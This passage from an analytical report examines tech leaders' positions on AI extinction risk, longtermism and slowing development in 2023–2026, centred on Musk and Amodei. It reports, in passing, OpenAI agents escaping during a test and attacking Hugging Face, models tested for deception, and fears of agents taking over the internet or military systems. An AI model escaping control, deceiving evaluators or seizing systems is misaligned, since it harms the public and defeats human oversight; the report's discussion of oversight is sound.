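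Musk's tone had changed by the Economist interview, recorded on 20 July 2026. He expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and thought the most likely result was "amazing abundance". He said the risk was "not zero", but he had decided to look on the bright side, and his philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride". He saw no way to stop AI, and added that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

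Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he still thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He did not give a number, but said that in the long run we are all dead and that the universe will eventually cool into a thin grey soup, so "it really is all about the journey".

A longtermist would strongly disagree that the eventual end of the universe is a reason to be relaxed about losing everything in the next decade. Beckstead thought the future might last 100 trillion years, and he wanted to protect it because so long a future would be worth having.

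Musk's view of the stop button is also closer to concern for people now alive than to longtermism. If the risk is between 10% and 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay for people now alive is at most eight months in Bostrom's simplest model from 2026, whereas a total utilitarian would wait more than 150 years. In 2022 Musk shared the paper in which Bostrom argued for putting safety before speed.

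However, Musk reached his conclusion more simply, by considering the most likely outcome rather than expected value. Someone offered a 90% chance of a fortune and a 10% chance of death would most likely end up rich by accepting, but may still have good reason to refuse.

Elsewhere in the interview, Musk's views sounded closer to those in MacAskill's book, which he had praised. He said he wanted whatever would carry consciousness furthest into the future, so that its "future light cone" (the whole region of space and time it could ever reach) would be as large as possible. But he also defended his control of SpaceX, saying he needed it to resist investors' demands for quick profits. In that context, he said that by the long term "I just mean in the five to 10 years", almost the same period that Greaves and MacAskill had used as an example of what longtermists do not mean.

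He was gloomier again in September. Asked at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles whether everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that everyone would die some day anyway. TRT Haber reported that he also said the dangers had become serious and would grow without more precautions, and that an AI might seize military systems and order the launch of a nuclear weapon. The attack on Hugging Face had become public since he recorded the interview. His mood may not be a reliable guide in any case, since he had told The Economist that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day.

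### Letting rivals test one another's models

To reduce the risk, Musk proposed that a company give its competitors a week or two to test a much more capable model before releasing it. The competitors would look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a tendency to deceive, and could make a problem public if the developer did not fix it. Governments would step in only if a company ignored a serious warning. He told The Economist that the scheme should start immediately, along with a call between the companies every week or two, and compared it to the American film industry's rating of its own films.

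He repeated the idea at the All-In Summit and said that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies should take part, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He admitted that nobody could force the Chinese companies to join, but thought an agreement with China was possible.

The proposal has advantages. Competitors understand the technology better than most officials do and would be glad to find faults. Musk pointed out that Amazon, not the government, had noticed the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos and alerted the White House. The proposal would also go further than the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats but not their unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should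 face peer review from rival labs* that xAI does not belong to the forum.

But a company that gains from delaying a rival may exaggerate a fault in the rival's model, and five companies that all want to release models quickly may become lenient with one another. The proposed check would also come in the last fortnight before release, too late to prevent accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents during one of the company's own tests.

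Musk once supported more independent oversight of AI. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). In September 2026 he wrote that Amodei was right, but later clarified that he agreed about the danger, not with all of Amodei's plan for slowing down.

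### Why he warns about AI and builds it

At the same summit, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling people that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that he compared this to a crazy game of four-dimensional chess. Musk had given an estimate at least as high while raising money for xAI. Three months before the summit, he had also sold the public shares in SpaceX, which included xAI.

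A change of mind in 2026 could explain why Musk now talks about enjoying the ride, but it cannot explain why he founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he asked others to pause. His tone did change between the pause letter and the Economist interview, but he still put the risk at 10% to 20% in 2024 and 2025, when xAI was well established.

Commercial ambition better explains what Musk did that month. xAI was entering the market late and had much to gain if its rivals stopped. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk sued for the same reason. He built xAI as an ordinary company that competed with other AI companies for investors and customers, and it released Grok 4 without the safety document that a cautious developer would have published.

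Yet he often says things that don't help sell xAI. In the interview he called Anthropic the leader in AI, said its model Fable was clearly the smartest, and predicted that money would not matter by 2036. He was already among the richest people in the world when he founded xAI, and he had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had an AI product to sell. He may want to win without caring much about the money.

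Musk's own explanation is that AI was coming whatever he did. He told The Economist that he had long declined to take part, except by creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said OpenAI had then led to Anthropic and both had sped up AI, which "wasn't really my intention". Since "all roads lead to acceleration", he could be sad about it or "join the club".

Musk's account is sincere enough to include an embarrassing admission, but it is a weak argument for founding xAI. If his last attempt to make AI safer by starting a company had sped up the race, he had reason to expect the same from the next one. As with Anthropic, a new company lowers the risk only if its greater care and its safety research outweigh the haste it causes. xAI's record gives little sign of greater care. A company that was no more careful than its rivals and had done little safety research would have made matters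 worse even if Musk were right about inevitability.

The explanation works better if Musk wanted influence over AI's views and output. He has called left-wing ideas programmed into AI the biggest existential danger, and he thinks truth-seeking is the key to safety. Someone with those beliefs could consider a chatbot with few restrictions safer and other companies' filters part of the threat. That would explain Grok's rudeness, but not the missing system card or the sexual images of children, since truth-seeking doesn't require such images.

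A desire for control may connect these motives. Musk asked for control of OpenAI in 2017, and after SpaceX's share sale he held about 80% of its votes, by Minton Beddoes's account, so shareholders could not remove him without his consent. An Economist editorial, reprinted in The Business Times as *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, found it paradoxical that such a power-hungry man was helping to build a technology that he expects to leave him powerless in as little as five years. Musk seems to accept this, and said it would be vanity to think he could control a machine so much cleverer than himself. But if he is right that machines will soon be in charge, the people building them now have a last chance to decide what the machines will value, and he has never been willing to leave that decision to Google or OpenAI.

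## Where other tech leaders stand, 2023 to 2026

Musk publicly praised a book about longtermism. Most other technology leaders who have warned of human extinction have done so without mentioning longtermism, and some other leaders think the danger is imaginary. The table classifies each man by what he said and when, because the views of his friends, donors or employees can be misleading.

| Leader | Date | Position |
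|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2022 | Called a book that argues for longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | Signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023 | Signed the same statement |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2023 | Signed the same statement |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | June 2023 | Called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" |
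| Marc Andreessen, investor | October 2023 | Wrote that slowing AI will cost lives |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | September 2026 | Implied that the industry does not need to slow down together |

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both spent heavily on causes that longtermists recommend, so people often count them as longtermists. Their gifts are good evidence that both men fear what AI might do. They are weak evidence of how much weight either gives to the far future, because a donor could support all of these causes for the sake of people alive today.

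### Warning of extinction without longtermism

On 30 May 2023, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it.

The sentence gives no reason for caring about extinction, so people could sign it whether or not they were longtermists. It also leaves out how likely extinction is and what anyone should do about it, which helps explain how the heads of three companies building advanced AI could sign it and continue building.

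Amodei has written the most about his reasons since then, and he seems to dislike the way many people talk about the far future. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that people often discuss radical AI futures in a "sci-fi" tone, and gave uploaded minds and space exploration as examples. Five of the six scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill use to estimate the number of future lives involve digital minds or space settlement. Amodei objected to the tone because it makes people take the claims less seriously. MacAskill weakened his definition of longtermism for a similar reason, so the complaint does not prove that Amodei rejects the philosophy.

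Amodei begins another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks humanity is entering such a period now. Longtermists similarly argue that this century is a time of perils on which all later centuries depend. But anyone living through a dangerous decade has reason to want to survive it, whatever comes afterwards. Amodei also warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

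### Accelerationism

Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, because delay means losing lives or value. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes his claims that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. Andreessen argues that AI would save lives through better medicine and safer cars, so slowing it will kill people. He calls deaths that could have been prevented by an AI that was never built "a form of murder".

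The manifesto has much in common with longtermism. Andreessen believes that the future could be far better than the present, that what people do now will help decide whether it is, and that a larger population would be good. He thinks the Earth could hold 50 billion people and that many more could live on other planets. Bostrom had similar hopes in 2003 when he estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that space colonization is delayed.

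Unlike Bostrom, Andreessen thinks humanity will reach a large future unless timid people get in the way. His manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes and calls the precautionary principle an enemy. A longtermist who believed that nothing could destroy the future would care only about speed, and so would be an accelerationist too.

Andreessen's argument about lives fails without this confidence, even counting only people now alive. At the death rate Bostrom uses, a month's delay would lead to at most about five million deaths, assuming AI would have prevented every one. Extinction would kill eight billion people. A month's pause would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one part in 1,600, so a reader can agree with Andreessen that delay leads to deaths and still want the pause. He calls preventable deaths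 murder, but the same standard would apply to a company that released a system it could have made safer.

In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen dismissed the risk, arguing that AI is a machine with no wants of its own and that expecting it to decide to kill people is a category error. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that month that fears of an AI takeover project human nature onto machines. These objections work better against fictional AI villains than against Bostrom, whose argument does not depend on machines having human motives. Thorstad's criticisms are a better reply to Bostrom.

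Andreessen also has a financial interest in fast AI development, since his firm has invested in at least one company developing frontier models. That does not refute his argument, but critics who think Amodei's warnings are self-interested should be equally suspicious of Andreessen.

### Replacement by AI and rule by AI

Some people believe that AI will replace humanity and don't mind. Musk claims that Larry Page told him something like this. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has openly argued for this view. In September 2023 he wrote on Twitter that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

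Sutton explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two years later. He said that nobody governs the whole world and that people do not agree about how it should be run. He argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at human-level machines, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He added that people can choose whether to see these new minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

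The steps support his prediction of succession better than they support his advice not to fear it. Everyone now alive will die, but people still have good reason to delay death and to care how it happens. Whether succession would be a loss also depends on what the successors are like. A total utilitarian might welcome them if they were conscious and happy, as Hendrycks fears, but would think the universe had lost almost everything of value if they felt nothing. A person-affecting theorist would ask what happened to the people who were replaced.

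In November 2026 several leaders argued about a milder idea, in which humans survive but AI makes the important decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company told her permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He feared it less than everyone dying. Because he is anonymous and was making a prediction, his remark is evidence of resignation inside one company, not of a philosophy its leaders share.

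Two weeks later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that heads of competing companies were attacking the view, which sources said was common at Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (Tahiti Infos, 2026) reported that Altman had said on 16 November that curing cancer would be a poor selling point if people had to live like Labradors in exchange, pampered by machines but with no say over the future. Musk had been more relaxed about the same comparison in July.

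Amodei replied in a post on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He distinguished such governance from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

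Tahiti Infos notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would give orders to people, and in February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to let AI decide in life-and-death cases. These remarks could fit his distinction, since a surgeon who defers to a machine about a tumour has not given it a vote. But the distinction will become harder to maintain if machines make most of the important decisions. Longtermism gives a reason to resist at that point, because permanent rule by even a benevolent AI would be the kind of lock-in MacAskill fears.

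### What the studies of AI executives measured

Three academic papers from 2025 examine the language of AI leaders and their critics. In the most systematic, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He listed 19 people with great influence over AI, including chief executives and investors, and analysed two texts by each of seven of them, all published between 2017 and 2025.

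Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that expressed or challenged this trust. He also marked how each writer answered worries about AI, since a leader who admits a danger and then offers only a technical fix may be reinforcing faith in technology. He gave the more forceful statements double weight and adjusted for the length of the text. The main score is the total in favour minus the total against.

The typical text leaned moderately towards faith in technology, but the texts varied widely. Ten of the 14 promised a near-utopia and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were an outlier in the opposite direction. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* tempered very high hopes with non-technological proposals and doubts about inevitability.

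These scores cannot show whether longtermism motivates anyone. No category covers appeals to future generations, and Pérez-Urbina thinks longtermism can either encourage warnings about existential risk or make the pursuit of general AI look necessary for humanity's future. He describes the scores as aids to closer reading, not as measures of what people believe. The sample contains nothing by Musk or Hassabis because he excluded interviews and short posts, and neither man had published a suitable text.

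Oldenburg and Papyshev compare only three documents: Andreessen's manifesto, a warning about superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a statement of principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They ask how each describes the future, society, technology and people's power to change course. Only Andreessen's manifesto comes from a technology executive, so the comparison is more useful for understanding how these positions affect debates over regulation than for understanding why companies exist.

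*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that hype about general AI advances a "cyberlibertarian and longtermist programme" which displaces democratic oversight. The paper explains well why promises about the distant future help people raise money, since nobody can check them soon. But it assumes much of what it needs to prove by treating longtermism as a strand of cyberlibertarianism, a form of free-market fundamentalism hostile to democratic government. Shulman and Thornley's proposals, for example, rely on democratic governments. Andreessen fits the description of a cyberlibertarian much better, but he regards talk of existential risk as an enemy.

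To show that longtermism motivates these leaders, a researcher would have to find appeals to future generations in their statements, then show that the leaders who make such appeals behave differently from those who don't.

### The exchange of September 2026

By 2026 some leaders who had signed the extinction statement were calling for slower development. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the signatories. On the day it appeared Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

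Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators on these terms.

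He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He said this could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the possible harm would grow from there.

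Both reasons concern people alive today, since damage to the internet within a year would hurt its current users. The benefits Amodei hopes for from AI are just as immediate. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Bostrom counts such losses from delay in his 2026 paper.

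Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones, and compares studying dangerous AI through them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Both the length and the timing of this slowdown are close to what is often best for people now alive in Bostrom's 2026 models. A total utilitarian with a free choice would usually wait far longer, though she might ask for a year or two because governments and companies would never agree to more.

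Several rivals agreed with Amodei the same weekend. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman, who promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Hassabis, who said Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" although the details needed work. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-wide standards body. None of the supporters quoted in the article appeals to future generations.

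Musk wrote only, "Dario is right." He soon added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not achieve Amodei's main aim, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, as Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

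Zuckerberg dissented on 15 September. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He differs from Andreessen and LeCun because delaying a model for those reasons means accepting that AI can be dangerous. His disagreement with Amodei seems to be about whether companies must act together.

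David Sacks, an investor who has often criticised Amodei, put that objection more harshly. He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that demanding preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for exemptions from competition law and called the large companies "a cartel by any other name". Altman had said companies could start without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

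In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's claim that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. However, the step Anthropic took alone gave outsiders access to its work and did not bind any competitor.

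### From the essay to December

Eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Outsiders would test and audit the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and regulators could block a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. A company with a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, to give human researchers time to study it.

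Amodei again rejected a complete pause for three reasons, some of which would matter more to a longtermist than others. First, he wants the benefits of AI, but a longtermist would gladly accept a delay if it made humanity safer. Second, he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. A longtermist could take that very seriously, because such a state might use AI to make its rule permanent. Third, he believes people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

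Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Anthropic's strategy depends on it, since a company cannot use its good practices to justify leading the race if good practices are not enough. Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted to go much further and had proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though many people who want their children to survive would find that objection strange.

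Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

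The delay partly supports Sacks's earlier claim that nothing prevented these companies from slowing down on their own. But six weeks is a modest sacrifice, and smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Anthropic says it will postpone the training again if its safeguards are not good enough in January.
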